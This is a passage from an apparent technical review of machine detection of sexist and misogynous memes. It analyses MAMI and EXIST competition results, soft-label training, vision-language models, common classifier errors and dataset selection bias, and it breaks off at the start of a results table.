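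Pictures can be more useful to a detector than the low score for tags suggests. A tag can record that a woman is present but not her expression, her pose or what is happening to her. In the MAMI competition, the organisers' image-only baseline, which did not use tags, did as well as their text-only baseline. Adding CLIP's image embeddings to Chaviaras and colleagues' meme system, which already used BLIP captions, raised its soft score from −0.658 to −0.492, a larger gain than any later change produced.

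The value of EXIST's brain recordings (EEG) is doubtful. Fasulo and colleagues compared 15,477 recordings and found no significant difference between sexist and non-sexist memes, or between categories of sexism. They found a statistically significant difference for the author's intention, but it was too small to be useful. This is surprising because Arcos and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.717 from EEG alone. Fasulo and colleagues looked only for linear differences, so Arcos and colleagues' classifier may have found a more complicated pattern. Their result would need to be reproduced before anyone relies on it.

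### Comparing memes with one another

Most detectors process each meme separately. MEMEWEAVER also compares the memes in a batch, 20 at a time when training on MAMI. For each pair, it calculates an affinity by transforming the two embeddings, multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. It then adds a weighted mixture of the batch's embeddings to each meme's own embedding. Leaving out some learned transformations, the new embedding of meme *i* is

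f′ᵢ = fᵢ + (1/m) × Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ fⱼ,

where m is the number of memes in the batch and Rᵢⱼ is the affinity between memes *i* and *j*. If the system has learned a high affinity between kitchen jokes, an ambiguous one can gain evidence from the clearer ones beside it.

Italiani and colleagues report that this step raised macro-F1 on MAMI from 71.8 to 77.4. But the trained system did only slightly worse when they gave it one test meme at a time, with nothing to compare it to. Most of the benefit must therefore come from the step's effect on training.

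The version without comparisons may just have needed more training. Both versions went through the training memes three times. The penalty for the version with comparisons fell quickly and then levelled off, while the penalty for the other version was still falling steadily at the end. Italiani and colleagues do not report a longer training run, so linking memes may help less than the results suggest.

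### Learning from split votes

EXIST's soft evaluation compares a system's prediction with the share of annotators who chose each answer, so several teams train on those shares instead of a single correct label.

For one correct label, the usual penalty for a sexist meme is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of "sexist". If four of six annotators called the meme sexist, the system can average the penalty over their votes:

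−(4/6) ln p − (2/6) ln(1 − p).

This is smallest when p is 4/6, or 0.67. Subtracting that smallest value gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The penalty is 0.06 for a prediction of 0.5, 0.20 for 0.9 and 0.91 for 0.99. Training with this penalty therefore pushes the prediction towards 0.67, whereas training on a majority label would push it towards 1.

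Fasulo and colleagues used KL divergence in the system that came first in the 2026 soft ranking for categories. They used Google's Gemini Embedding 2 to convert each meme into 768 numbers, and trained only a small network on those numbers, with 3.5 million adjustable parameters. The network predicts the answers to EXIST's three questions together.

Training on three questions at once requires deciding how much each should count. The team let the system learn this by giving question *i*, with penalty Lᵢ, its own adjustable number σᵢ and minimising the sum of

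Lᵢ/(2σᵢ²) + ln σᵢ.

For a fixed Lᵢ, this is smallest when σᵢ² = Lᵢ, which makes the question's weight 1/(2Lᵢ). A question with twice the penalty gets half the weight, so it doesn't dominate training. The ln σᵢ term prevents the system from reducing a question's weight to almost zero by making σᵢ very large.

In *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026*, Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila (2026) tested soft and hard labels more directly. Their system uses XLM-RoBERTa to predict a meme author's intention from the text alone. The table shows its scores on held-back training memes. The combined version weights the KL penalty at 0.7 and the hard-label penalty at 0.3.

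| Trained on | Normalised soft score | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.142 | 0.348 |
| Soft labels (KL) | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Both | 0.315 | 0.354 |

Soft labels more than doubled the soft score, and adding hard labels recovered the loss in F1. But the first two rows differ in more than label type. The hard-label penalty applied only to memes with a clear majority, which excluded 835 of the 3,984 training memes. It also gave judgemental memes about four times the weight of non-sexist ones. That weighting biases the system towards predicting "judgemental" more often than annotators chose it, which probably lowered the soft score.

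Chaviaras and colleagues trained boosted decision trees to predict the vote shares, with each new tree correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. They left tied memes out of training, even though the soft evaluation includes them and a 3–3 vote gives a usable target of 0.5.

Their features also included the mix of genders, ages, ethnicities, education levels and countries among the annotators who had labelled each meme. EXIST assigned every meme annotators with the same mix of genders and age groups, so those two features should be nearly constant and of no use to the trees. The other three could help predict a vote, but a platform couldn't use them because nobody has voted on a new post.

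### Scores on MAMI

The best system in the 2022 competition reached a macro-F1 of 0.834 on deciding whether a meme was misogynous. Macro-F1 can't exceed accuracy when the two classes are equally large, so this system classified at least 834 of the 1,000 test memes correctly. The median score was 0.679, just above the 0.650 of the organisers' best simple baseline. The best score for identifying the types of misogyny was a weighted F1 of 0.731.

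Later papers often omit the competition winner's score of 83.4 from their comparisons. For example, Italiani and colleagues describe MEMEWEAVER's 77.4 as a new state of the art on MAMI, although the winner scored higher on the same test memes. They compare it with four methods published between 2021 and 2025, which scored from 67.2 to 75.1 in their table. MEMEWEAVER does have the advantage of being small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card.

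Wizwand's *harmful meme detection*, a web page that collects published results, lists more recent accuracies on MAMI of 85.5% for a method called ALARM and 84.9% for another entry. If these second-hand figures refer to the official test set, the best accuracy has risen by at most about two percentage points since 2022.

### Scores on EXIST

Far more teams have recently started working on EXIST's memes. In 2025 the three meme tasks received 66 sets of results, or runs, from at most 15 teams per task. According to the EXIST 2026 website, the 2026 edition drew 122 teams and 1,306 runs, 939 of them for memes.

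The table compares the best normalised scores of 2025 with those of Fasulo and colleagues in 2026. The maximum raw scores are the same in both years, which indicates that the correct labels for the test memes didn't change.

| Task | Evaluation | Best run in 2025 | Fasulo and colleagues in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | Soft | 0.511 | 0.537 (4th) |
| Intention | Soft | 0.326 | 0.429 (4th) |
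| Categories | Soft | 0.247 | 0.347 (1st) |
| Sexist or not | Hard | 0.688 | 0.636 (14th) |
| Intention | Hard | 0.578 | 0.501 (12th) |
| Categories | Hard | 0.505 | 0.418 (8th) |

Soft scores have improved. The best score for categories was 0.246 on the EXIST (2024) leaderboard, barely changed in 2025, and rose by 0.10 in 2026. The text-only system of Munisamy and colleagues scored 0.323 for intention, which would have come second in 2025 but ranked 40th of 118 runs in 2026. But few runs competed in the soft rankings in 2025, so part of the rise may reflect more attempts.

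The hard rankings have also become more competitive. Fasulo and colleagues would have come fourth in all three in 2025, but they placed between 8th and 14th in 2026. They trained for the soft evaluation and left the threshold for the hard one at the standard 0.5.

The best yes/no score in 2025 was 0.688, which corresponds to classifying roughly 80% of the memes correctly. The same run had an F1 of 0.781 for the sexist class, compared with 0.682 for a program that flags every meme. Identifying intention and categories is harder, and the best macro-F1 scores in 2025 were 0.563 for intention and 0.576 for categories.

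A high place in the soft rankings doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. EXIST also reports cross-entropy, the average penalty over the annotators' votes, where lower is better. Predicting 50% for every meme would give 1.00, and predicting the annotators' exact shares would give 0.585. The run that won the soft yes/no ranking in 2025 had 1.01, slightly worse than always predicting 50%. The best run by Chaviaras and colleagues in 2026 had 0.92, although its official soft score was lower. Detectors are still poor at predicting how divided people will be about a particular meme.

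Small differences in rank also mean little. Fasulo and colleagues submitted two versions of their system that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. One came 4th in the soft ranking for intention, with a score of 0.429, and the other came 7th, with 0.399.

### Large models, with and without training

Vision-language models such as Qwen2.5-VL can take a meme as input and output text. Developers can fine-tune them on labelled memes, but adjusting billions of parameters takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction. For example, a layer that multiplies by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million parameters. A rank-16 correction is the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of the original number.

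A large model can also do the task without training on labelled memes, an approach called zero-shot classification. The table shows macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for the three models that Italiani and colleagues prompted and for the best version of MEMEWEAVER on each dataset.

| Model | MAMI | EXIST, English | EXIST, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 70.0 | 65.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.1 | 70.1 | 58.2 |
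| Qwen2.5-VL | 74.8 | 72.1 | 66.7 |
| MEMEWEAVER (trained) | 77.4 | 73.6 | 67.2 |

On EXIST, Qwen2.5-VL scored within two points of the trained system in each language, even closer than on MAMI. Italiani and colleagues conclude that their system is more consistent across languages than the prompted models. This is true for Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini but not for Qwen2.5-VL, whose gap between English and Spanish is 5.4 points, compared with 6.4 for this version of MEMEWEAVER.

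The EXIST scores in this table aren't comparable with the official rankings. Italiani and colleagues made their own test set from EXIST's training memes, and it seems to include memes on which annotators were evenly split, which the official hard evaluation leaves out. In their test set, 66% of memes are labelled sexist, the proportion expected if ties count as sexist.

In the official EXIST competition in 2025, a general-purpose model beat the specialised systems. A team called CogniCIC used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and came first in all three hard rankings for memes. Plaza and colleagues don't mention any training of Claude on EXIST's memes. Nowakowski, Calogiuri and colleagues (2025), in *GrootWatch at EXIST 2025*, also used a vision-language model and came second in all three. CogniCIC's lead on the yes/no decision was small, 0.688 against 0.683.

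CogniCIC didn't enter the soft rankings for memes. A single yes/no answer doesn't show what share of annotators would agree with it, so a prompted model needs another way to estimate that share. Italiani, Maqbool and colleagues (2025), in *TrankilTwice at EXIST2025*, combined prompted language models with text and image encoders and links between memes. Their system ranked first in the soft ranking for the yes/no decision that year.

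All these general-purpose models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results probably understate what newer ones can do.

### Do the scores hold on another dataset?

A direct test would be to train a detector on MAMI and run it unchanged on EXIST, or the reverse. None of the systems described here was tested this way. Italiani and colleagues came closest by training on MAMI and then on EXIST, but they reported scores only after the EXIST training, so those scores don't show how well the detector would have done on EXIST with only the MAMI training.

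Chopard and Rawlings (2025), in *Generalizable BERT-Based Cross-Media Sexism Classification*, trained models on the text of EXIST's tweets and applied them to the text of its memes. They report that the models performed well at both detecting sexism and classifying intention, which suggests that some of the wording of sexism carries over from tweets to memes. Moving from tweets to memes within EXIST is an easier test than moving to MAMI, however, because EXIST defines sexism the same way for both.

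A detector's scores can be similar across one collection. One version of Fasulo and colleagues' system had a soft yes/no score of 0.532 on memes they held back from training and 0.530 on the official test memes. But the EXIST organisers found both sets through the same Google Images searches, so these scores are little evidence of how the system would do on memes from elsewhere. Even within MAMI, detectors have scored well on held-back training memes and clearly worse on the official test set.

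The difference in definitions alone would lower the scores of a detector trained on MAMI and tested on EXIST. Suppose the detector followed MAMI's rule perfectly and never flagged a meme that condemns sexism. EXIST labels such memes "judgemental" and counts them as sexist. Using the official labels, Munisamy and colleagues count 446 of them in the training data, while Arcos and colleagues report 405. By the higher count, the detector would catch at most 1,557 of the 2,003 sexist memes. Even with no other mistakes, its recall would be about 0.78 and its F1 for the sexist class about 0.87. A detector trained on EXIST and tested on MAMI would wrongly flag feminist replies.

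## Which memes do detectors get wrong?

The systems in the MAMI competition flagged harmless memes far more often than they missed misogynous ones. Fersini and colleagues counted how many of the 65 teams got each of the 1,000 test memes wrong.

| Teams that got the meme wrong | Misogynous memes passed as harmless (of 500) | Harmless memes flagged as misogynous (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 16 (a quarter) | 128 (26%) | 340 (68%) |
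| At least 33 (half) | 46 (9%) | 220 (44%) |
| At least 49 (three-quarters) | 12 (2%) | 109 (22%) |

Fersini and colleagues write in one place that the systems favour recall over precision, and in another place the opposite. The counts support the first statement, since systems that favoured precision would rarely flag a harmless meme.

A platform that ran all 65 systems and followed the majority would catch 454 of the 500 misogynous memes but also flag 220 harmless ones (middle row), for a macro-F1 of 0.73. The best single system reached 0.83. Voting helps less when systems make the same mistakes, as these often did.

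### What the wrongly flagged memes contain

Fersini and colleagues examined the 109 harmless memes that at least 49 teams flagged. Most contain words or pictures that are common in misogynous memes. About 38% have words or phrases such as "woman", "man", "fat", "kitchen", "dishwasher" or "make me a sandwich". Close-ups of women, often emphasising the neckline or make-up, appear in 31%. About 10% show famous characters or actors, such as Willy Wonka, or Ryan Gosling with the words "hey girl", whom people combine with all kinds of messages.

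These shares don't prove that the words and close-ups caused the errors. The organisers searched for memes about women, so many of the harmless memes that systems classified correctly probably contain the same things. If "woman" or "kitchen" were equally common in those memes, the words wouldn't explain the errors. Fersini and colleagues don't report that comparison, although the uneven use of such words in the training memes makes the words a likely cause.

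Seven of the 109 memes reverse a sexist message. They contain a stock phrase such as "back to the kitchen", or a scene of violence, but something else in the text or picture gives the meme the opposite meaning. The invented meme about a surgeon who quotes her patient's insult works this way. A detector has to recognise that the meme contains an insult and turns it against the person who said it. The number may be small because the test set contains few such memes, and Fersini and colleagues don't report how many of them the systems got right.

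Feminist memes were also among the 109, though the organisers don't say how many. These flags are mistakes under MAMI's rule, but some would be correct under EXIST's.

### What the missed memes contain

Of the 12 misogynous memes that at least 49 of the 65 teams missed, five objectify women in a way that is clear only from the text and picture together. Four concern violence, either physical violence in the picture or sexual violence that is only implied. One of the 12 was missed by 63 teams. All 65 teams detected 14 other misogynous memes.

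Rizzi and colleagues collected a larger group of misogynous memes that at least one of three models had missed. The models use both text and image, and the researchers had already adjusted them to reduce bias.

| Kind of meme | Share of missed memes | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit sexual reference | 44% | An object that resembles part of a woman's body, with neutral text |
| Couple dynamics | 20% | A jealous, unfaithful or domineering wife or girlfriend |
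| Call to violence | 18% | A bruised woman, or a man attacking one, with neutral text |
| Ugliness | 17% | A woman who doesn't meet common beauty standards, with neutral text |
| Comparison | 7% | A woman beside an animal, an object or a cartoon character |
| Famous people | 6% | A man known for abusing women, or a famous woman's name on a picture of an animal |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a meme can be of more than one kind. They are consistent with a total of 230 memes, of which 102 would contain an implicit sexual reference.

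These memes are difficult for different reasons. To recognise an implicit sexual reference, a system has to combine two parts that are innocent on their own. To understand a meme about a famous abuser, it needs to know what he did, which isn't stated in the meme. A meme that compares a woman to an animal may need no text, since the joke is made by placing them side by side. Rizzi and colleagues point out that software can detect an attack in progress fairly easily, but has more trouble with the results of an attack, such as bruises, or with encouragement to commit one.

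However, the table doesn't show which kind is hardest. Implicit sexual references could lead the list only because they are common in MAMI. Finding the hardest kind would require knowing how many memes of each kind the models caught. The selection is also much broader than Fersini and colleagues' group of 12, since a meme was included if any one of three models missed it.

### Errors on the types of misogyny

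Fersini and colleagues did the same count for the four types of misogyny, which 41 teams tried to identify. Their percentages for stereotype and objectification are wrong or misplaced. For example, they report that at least 11 teams wrongly labelled 278 memes "stereotype", and give this as 79.43%, which is 278 divided by the 350 memes that do have the label. The false positive rate should be 278 divided by the 650 memes without the label, or 43%.

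The next table gives corrected rates for the memes that at least 31 of the 41 teams got wrong.

| Type | Missed, among memes with this type | Wrongly added, among memes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shaming | 25 of 146 (17%) | 7 of 854 (1%) |
| Violence | 32 of 153 (21%) | 1 of 847 (0.1%) |
| Stereotype | 34 of 350 (10%) | 97 of 650 (15%) |
| Objectification | 21 of 348 (6%) | 125 of 652 (19%) |

The rate of wrongly added "stereotype" labels is five times the rate of missed ones in the published version (27.7% against 5.2%), but only one and a half times that rate in the corrected version.

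The percentages may also be right, and the organisers may have accidentally swapped the counts of missed and wrongly added labels. In that case, at least 31 teams missed 97 of the 350 stereotype memes (28%) and 125 of the 348 objectification memes (36%), and rarely added either label wrongly. This would fit the data, because both types are much more common in the test set than in the training set, which should lead systems to apply these labels too rarely.

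The printed counts are still more likely to be right. The organisers report that the most common mistake with stereotypes was adding the label wrongly, typically to memes about men in the kitchen. Systems that flagged so many harmless memes would also have given many of them a type. Only the teams' individual answers could show for certain whether the counts are correct.

The figures for shaming and violence don't have this problem, and most of the errors there were misses. The typical missed shaming meme ridicules an overweight woman by comparing her, openly or by implication, with a narrow ideal of beauty. In the typical missed violence meme, only the picture or only the text is violent. At least three-quarters of the teams missed the violence in 32 memes, but in the yes/no task only 12 misogynous memes were judged harmless by that many teams. Some systems must therefore have recognised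 that a violent meme was misogynous without recognising the violence.

The organisers left open whether, for the men in the kitchen, the systems had detected benevolent sexism or only reacted to the kitchen. The scores can't distinguish the two, because both lead to the same label. One test would be to keep the picture and replace the text with something unrelated to women. If a system still applied the "stereotype" label, it would be reacting to the kitchen.

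### Old errors in newer models

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested whether background knowledge helps a classifier label MAMI's memes. Google's chat model Gemini 2.0 Flash described each picture and wrote a short paragraph explaining the meme's references and implied meaning. A small neural network, trained on MAMI's labels, then classified each meme from the description, the explanation and the caption.

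The explanations raised macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.85 but also caused new errors. Of about 2,200 test memes, 131 went from a correct answer to a wrong one, including 63 harmless memes that the classifier now flagged. To raise the score by six points despite these errors, the explanations must have corrected roughly 260 others.

One of the 63 shows four historical pictures of women, with captions about the different things that empower them. Gemini correctly explained that the meme supports women's freedom to choose, but the classifier, which was trained on MAMI's labels, still flagged it. The researchers suspect the error came from words such as "modesty", "feminism" and "empowerment", which people often use sarcastically in MAMI's memes.

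Text classifiers trained on EXIST make similar mistakes. The text-only system of Munisamy and colleagues flagged a Spanish meme about not wanting to get out of bed until you remember that you are "an empowered and independent woman". All six annotators had labelled it not sexist, but the system gave that label a probability of only 22%. Nowakowski and colleagues' model for tweets flagged a joke about a pregnant driver who told a state trooper that she was travelling with another person. They blame the words "woman" and "pregnant", which stood out in the tweets their model misclassified. As with MAMI, this explanation is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

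Detectors also still make errors on memes that show famous people. Gemini wrote an explanation for a misogynous meme with a picture of Bill Cosby, the comedian whom many women have accused of drugging and assaulting them. The explanation misidentified him as a character from a sitcom other than his own and described the joke as a warning about drinking too much. The classifier had detected the meme on its own but missed it when given this explanation.

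Older chat models also missed cruelty that a meme only implies. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-7B, Qwen-VL, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku on 500 memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes collection. All four took a joke about a child with cancer literally and labelled it harmless. They also flagged some harmless memes because of sensitive words. Giving a model examples did not always help. LLaVA-7B recognised Nazi soldiers in one hateful meme without labelled examples, but with three in the prompt, it described the same picture as a harmless old photograph.

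Violence that appears only in the picture is another old problem for detectors. *A Context-aware Attention and Graph Neural Network-based Multimodal Framework for Misogyny Detection* (2025) compares six models on four memes. All six caught the one with strong language against women, but VisualBERT and ViLT missed one that showed violence against women. The researchers' own model got all four right. The comparison can illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is, because it uses only four memes and the researchers chose them.

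Shaming is still difficult too. In the 2025 experiment, Gemini also classified memes directly, using a prompt that named the four types without defining them. Its F1 was 0.46 for shaming, 0.60 for stereotype, 0.63 for violence and 0.71 for objectification. Every trained system in the experiment also scored lowest on shaming. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because violence is even rarer in MAMI.

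A chat model can give reasons for its answer. Gemini, for example, explained that a joke about a woman confused by a car engine relies on the stereotype that women belong in the kitchen. But such reasons may not solve the puzzle of the men in the kitchen, because Chowdhury and colleagues found that models can give a correct answer with a false reason. LLaVA-7B correctly labelled a misogynistic meme about feminists as hateful, but its explanation quoted a phrase that isn't in the meme. The answer would still count as correct in an accuracy score. An explanation that mentions benevolent sexism would therefore be weak evidence that the model based its answer on that sexism.

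Detectors do not flag too many harmless memes as consistently as they make these individual errors. Fersini and colleagues trained two models on the text and images of *MAMITA*, their collection of Italian memes. Judged by the experts' labels, mCLIP missed 37% of the misogynous memes and flagged 14% of the harmless ones, the reverse of the pattern in MAMI. The better model, mBLIP, missed 18% and flagged 15%. Neither model's errors were related to how much the annotators had disagreed, so the misclassified memes were not simply ones that people find ambiguous.

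Gemini's errors were also nearly balanced when it classified MAMI's memes directly, with an F1 of 0.87 for misogynous memes and about 0.85 for harmless ones. The imaginary vote among MAMI's 65 teams scored 0.77 and 0.68. But *MAMITA* and the Gemini experiment both tested systems on held-back memes from one pooled collection. Rizzi and colleagues' classifier also made fairly balanced errors on held-back memes from MAMI's training collection, but it flagged far more harmless memes on the official test set. Much of the imbalance in the competition may therefore come from differences between MAMI's training and test memes. A platform would face a similar problem, because the memes its users post will differ from those its detector learned from.

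Gemini 2.0 Flash, from around the start of 2025, is the newest chat model in these error analyses. Current models are much stronger and may well make fewer of these mistakes.

### Condemnation mistaken for endorsement

EXIST requires systems to classify the author's intention, which directly tests whether they can tell sexism from criticism of it. Munisamy and colleagues' text-only system almost completely failed to recognise condemnation, with an F1 of 0.071 for the "judgemental" label on 598 held-back memes.

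The system labelled 43 memes as judgemental, and the score implies that about four of those labels were correct. About 67 of the 598 memes should have received that label, so picking 43 at random would have found about five. The system never used the label in the first two of its six rounds of training.

Munisamy and colleagues suggest that the missing pictures partly explain these errors, which is plausible because a facial expression or a caricature can show that a caption is ironic. But one of their examples is understandable from its text alone. It describes sitting at the family table while the father gets the biggest piece of fried fish and the mother the smallest. Four of six annotators considered this a criticism of sexism, but the system gave "not sexist" a probability of 63%. Readers have to recognise for themselves that the scene is unfair, because the text contains no insult or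 stock phrase.

The system also failed to flag a meme that reads "I crave a relationship with traditional gender roles", which four annotators considered directly sexist. These examples and the flagged meme about an empowered woman suggest that the system responded more to vocabulary than to attitude. But Munisamy and colleagues chose one error for each correct label, so the three examples can't show how often this happened.

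The paper also describes the "judgemental" label as implicit or ironic sexism, but the organisers define it by the author's intention to judge, according to *Why EXIST?*, a page from UNED, the Spanish university that hosts the competition's website. The difference didn't affect the training, because the system learned from the annotators' votes. It would matter for a chat model that relied on the definition in its prompt, since irony can support sexism as well as attack it.

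Systems that use the picture do better at classifying intention, but the task remains difficult. On the official test memes, Munisamy and colleagues' system had a macro-F1 of 0.42 across "not sexist", "direct" and "judgemental", compared with 0.56 for the best 2025 entry, which used Claude 3.7. Fasulo and colleagues' system, which processes text and image together, scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on their own held-back memes. These systems also differ in size and in how they were built, so the gap doesn't show how much the picture helps. The averages also don't show how often the stronger systems mistook a feminist reply for the sexism it quotes.

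Some of these errors involve memes whose labels are doubtful. Annotators barely agreed on intention, with a kappa of about 0.19 according to Arcos and colleagues, and a meme can count as judgemental with only three of six votes. A system that labels such a meme "direct" may be giving the same answer as a large minority of annotators. The reversed memes in MAMI are stronger evidence of a real weakness, because annotators agreed much more closely on MAMI's yes/no label, with a kappa of 0.58, and at least 49 teams still flagged these memes.

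## What do classifiers learn from how women are shown in training data?

Many of the harmless memes that MAMI's systems flagged contain a word such as "dishwasher" or a close-up of a woman, neither of which is an insult. The systems probably learned to associate them with misogyny from the training memes, whose content depended on where the organisers had looked.

### Where the memes came from

Fersini and colleagues searched Twitter, Reddit and websites for making and sharing memes, such as 9GAG and Imgur. To find enough misogynous memes, they looked for threads of memes about women and conversations involving people who call themselves anti-women or anti-feminist, including on the website MGTOW ("Men Going Their Own Way"). They also followed discussions of recent events involving famous women, such as Michelle Obama, and searched for keywords and hashtags such as #girl, #girlfriend, #women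 and #feminist. Annotators labelled 15,000 memes, and the organisers released 11,000 of them.

Such a search is likely to find a misogynous joke about dishwashers but not a meme about a leaking dishwasher, which has nothing to do with women. Suppose 1,000 memes online mention dishwashers and 100 of them are misogynous. If the search finds 50 of those 100 but only 10 of the other 900, 83% of the dishwasher memes in the collection are misogynous, compared with 10% online.

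With nothing else to go on, a classifier trained on this collection would learn to give a dishwasher meme a probability of about 0.83 of being misogynous, because the training penalty is smallest when the probability matches the share of dishwasher memes labelled misogynous in the training data. That estimate fits the collection but is far too high for the internet as a whole. Rizzi and colleagues call this sample bias, a form of selection bias in which a feature is associated with a label in the collected examples but not in the wider population.

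For EXIST, Plaza and colleagues compiled 250 search terms, 112 in English and 138 in Spanish, that tend to lead to sexist memes. They entered each term in Google Images, took the first 100 results, and removed advertisements, duplicates and pictures without text. Some terms produced many more memes than others, so they dropped the most unbalanced terms and kept only those with at least five memes. They then chose memes at random while controlling how many came from each term.

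The organisers write that they chose memes at random to avoid selection bias. This keeps a few terms from dominating the collection, but every meme still had to appear among the first 100 results for a term that leads to sexist memes, so the leaking dishwasher is probably missing here too. When the organisers collected tweets, they also searched for expressions that are less common in sexist contexts, but they mention no such terms when they describe the meme collection.

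Google's ranking also affects which images a search returns. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) analysed more than 20,000 images and websites. Searches for "Brazilian women", "Thai women" or "Ukrainian women" were more likely to return sexually suggestive pictures than searches for "American women". DW searched for women by nationality rather than for memes, so its figures don't apply directly to EXIST. It also used Google's own software to rate the pictures, and such software can rate women differently from men.

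### A score for words and objects

Rizzi and colleagues measured how strongly each word or depicted object is tied to one of MAMI's labels. They treated a meme m as a set of elements Tₘ, made up of the words in its text and the tags that image-recognition software assigned to its picture. The bias score of an element e is

S(e) = (1/|Mₑ|) × Σ [P(misogynous | Tₘ) − P(misogynous | Tₘ without e)],

where Mₑ is the set of memes that contain e and the sum runs over those memes. In words, S is the average change in the estimated probability of "misogynous" when e is removed from the memes that contain it. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive score ties the element to the misogynous label.

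The probabilities come from a simple method called naive Bayes. For each label, it multiplies the share of memes with that label by the frequency of each of the meme's elements in those memes. It then divides the product for "misogynous" by the sum of the two products.

Suppose half the memes are misogynous, and "dishwasher" appears in 2% of the misogynous memes and 0.4% of the others. All other words are equally common in both classes, so they don't affect the probability that a meme is misogynous. That probability is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.004) = 0.83 with "dishwasher" and 0.50 without it. The difference is the same for every meme that contains the word, so S is 0.33.

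In real memes, the other words also affect the probability. If they already put the odds of misogyny at 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95, adding "dishwasher" raises the odds to 95 to 1, or 0.99. The word then changes the probability by only 0.04, although it is just as unevenly distributed as before. A word can therefore have a modest score despite a large imbalance.

A high score always requires a large imbalance. An element that is r times as common in misogynous memes as in other memes multiplies the odds that a meme is misogynous by r. This changes the probability by at most (√r − 1)/(√r + 1), which is 0.38 when r is 5. Readers can therefore use a published score to calculate a minimum value for r.

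Rizzi and colleagues designed S to replace an older measure, the Polarized Weirdness Index, which divides a word's relative frequency in one class by its relative frequency elsewhere. On MAMI, that index is infinite for "saber", which appears in only one meme, a misogynous one, and so could hardly influence a classifier.

### What the scores show

The table gives some of the highest and lowest scores that Rizzi and colleagues found in MAMI's training memes.

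| Tag for the picture | S | Word in the text | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 0.36 | dishwasher | 0.34 |
| Broom | 0.35 | chick | 0.29 |
| Nudity | 0.33 | demotivational | 0.29 |
| Woman | 0.17 | imgur | 0.27 |
| Car | 0.02 | developer | −0.22 |
| Kitchen utensil | −0.16 | ambulance | −0.24 |
| Cat | −0.28 | memeshappen | −0.30 |

The score for the "woman" tag looks modest but probably matters most, because the tag can affect many more memes. Software assigned it to 48% of the training memes, about 39 times as many as contain the word "dishwasher" (1.2%).

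To produce a score of 0.165, the tag must be at least about 1.95 times as common in misogynous memes as in harmless ones. Given its overall frequency, it must apply to at least about 63% of the misogynous memes and at most about 32% of the harmless ones.

At least about two-thirds of the memes tagged "woman" are therefore misogynous. A classifier given only the information that a picture shows a woman would estimate the probability of misogyny at about 0.66, above the usual threshold of 0.5 for labelling a meme misogynous. Under the annotation guidelines, a meme is not misogynous merely because it is about women, and the annotators may have followed this rule perfectly. The association comes from which memes are in the collection, so it would be there even if every label were correct.

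Surprisingly, pictures of kitchens were at most slightly more common in misogynous memes than in harmless ones. Rizzi and colleagues used only 14 tags and list the five highest and five lowest scores. "Kitchen" is in neither group, so its score lies between −0.15 and 0.02. Pictures of crockery and kitchen utensils were more common in harmless memes. If detectors give too much weight to kitchens, the cause is more likely to be stock phrases in the text about where women belong, or particular objects such as dishwashers and brooms.

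The names of websites are the clearest evidence of selection bias, because they have no connection with women. Many meme-making sites print their address on the picture, and the software that transcribes the text picks it up. "Imgur", "motifake" and "bestdemotivationalposters" all score between 0.25 and 0.28. According to Rizzi and colleagues, the organisers used such sites to collect misogynous memes but not harmless ones. "Memeshappen" and "memecrunch", by contrast, are tied to the harmless label. A classifier could label many memes correctly by recognising where they came from, but it would then mislabel a harmless joke from Motifake.

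Other associations probably reflect what misogynous jokes are about. In *Misogynous Memes Recognition*, Balducci, Rizzi and Fersini (2025) repeated the analysis and found a score of 0.30 for "chloroform", which they distinguish from the words used to search for memes. Jokes about drugging women are misogynous wherever they appear. Because people also mention chloroform in jokes about chemistry lessons or films, collecting more ordinary memes would weaken such an association, but probably wouldn't remove it.

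### Earrings, lips and the independence assumption

Balducci and colleagues used different software and didn't restrict themselves to the 14 tags that Rizzi and colleagues had selected. The highest-scoring tags were "woman", "earring", "lip" and "strap", all at 0.11, followed closely by "eyebrow", "girl", "teeth" and "dress". The lowest scores were −0.27 for "penguin" and −0.26 for "cat". Apart from a few objects, the tags tied to misogyny describe how a woman looks in a photograph.

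The score for "woman" fell from 0.17 to 0.11, but this doesn't mean that the bias shrank, because with more tags the same association is divided among them. Naive Bayes assumes that elements occur independently of one another within each class, which is false for women, lips and earrings. If each of these three tags were twice as common in misogynous memes as in others, "woman" alone would raise the probability that a meme is misogynous from 0.50 to 0.67, a change of 0.17. If "lip" and "earring" were also present, those two would raise it to 0.80, and "woman" would add only 0.09.

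The independence assumption also exaggerates the total. If lips and earrings appeared only in pictures tagged "woman", and equally often in both classes of those pictures, they would add no information beyond the tag. The correct probability would still be 0.67, but naive Bayes would estimate 0.89. Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption probably fails for most real memes. The scores are therefore better for finding suspicious elements than for measuring how much each one contributes.

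S also describes the dataset and can be calculated without training a detector. The same word can affect two detectors quite differently, even if they were trained on the same memes. Rizzi and colleagues give the example of website names, which usually come at the end of the text, outside any sentence, and so have less influence on the list of numbers that represents the whole text. A score of 0.27 for "imgur" therefore doesn't mean that the word raises a detector's output by 0.27. The word may hardly affect the output, or related words with low scores may affect it.

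### The fall on the test memes

Classifiers that rely on such associations should do well on memes from the same sources and worse on others. Rizzi and colleagues first tested seven models by cross-validation, which divides the training memes into ten parts and uses each part in turn to test a model trained on the others. They then tested the models on MAMI's official test set. The last two columns show the share of harmless memes that each model classified correctly.

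| Model uses | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, test set | Harmless let through, cross-validation | Harmless let through, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
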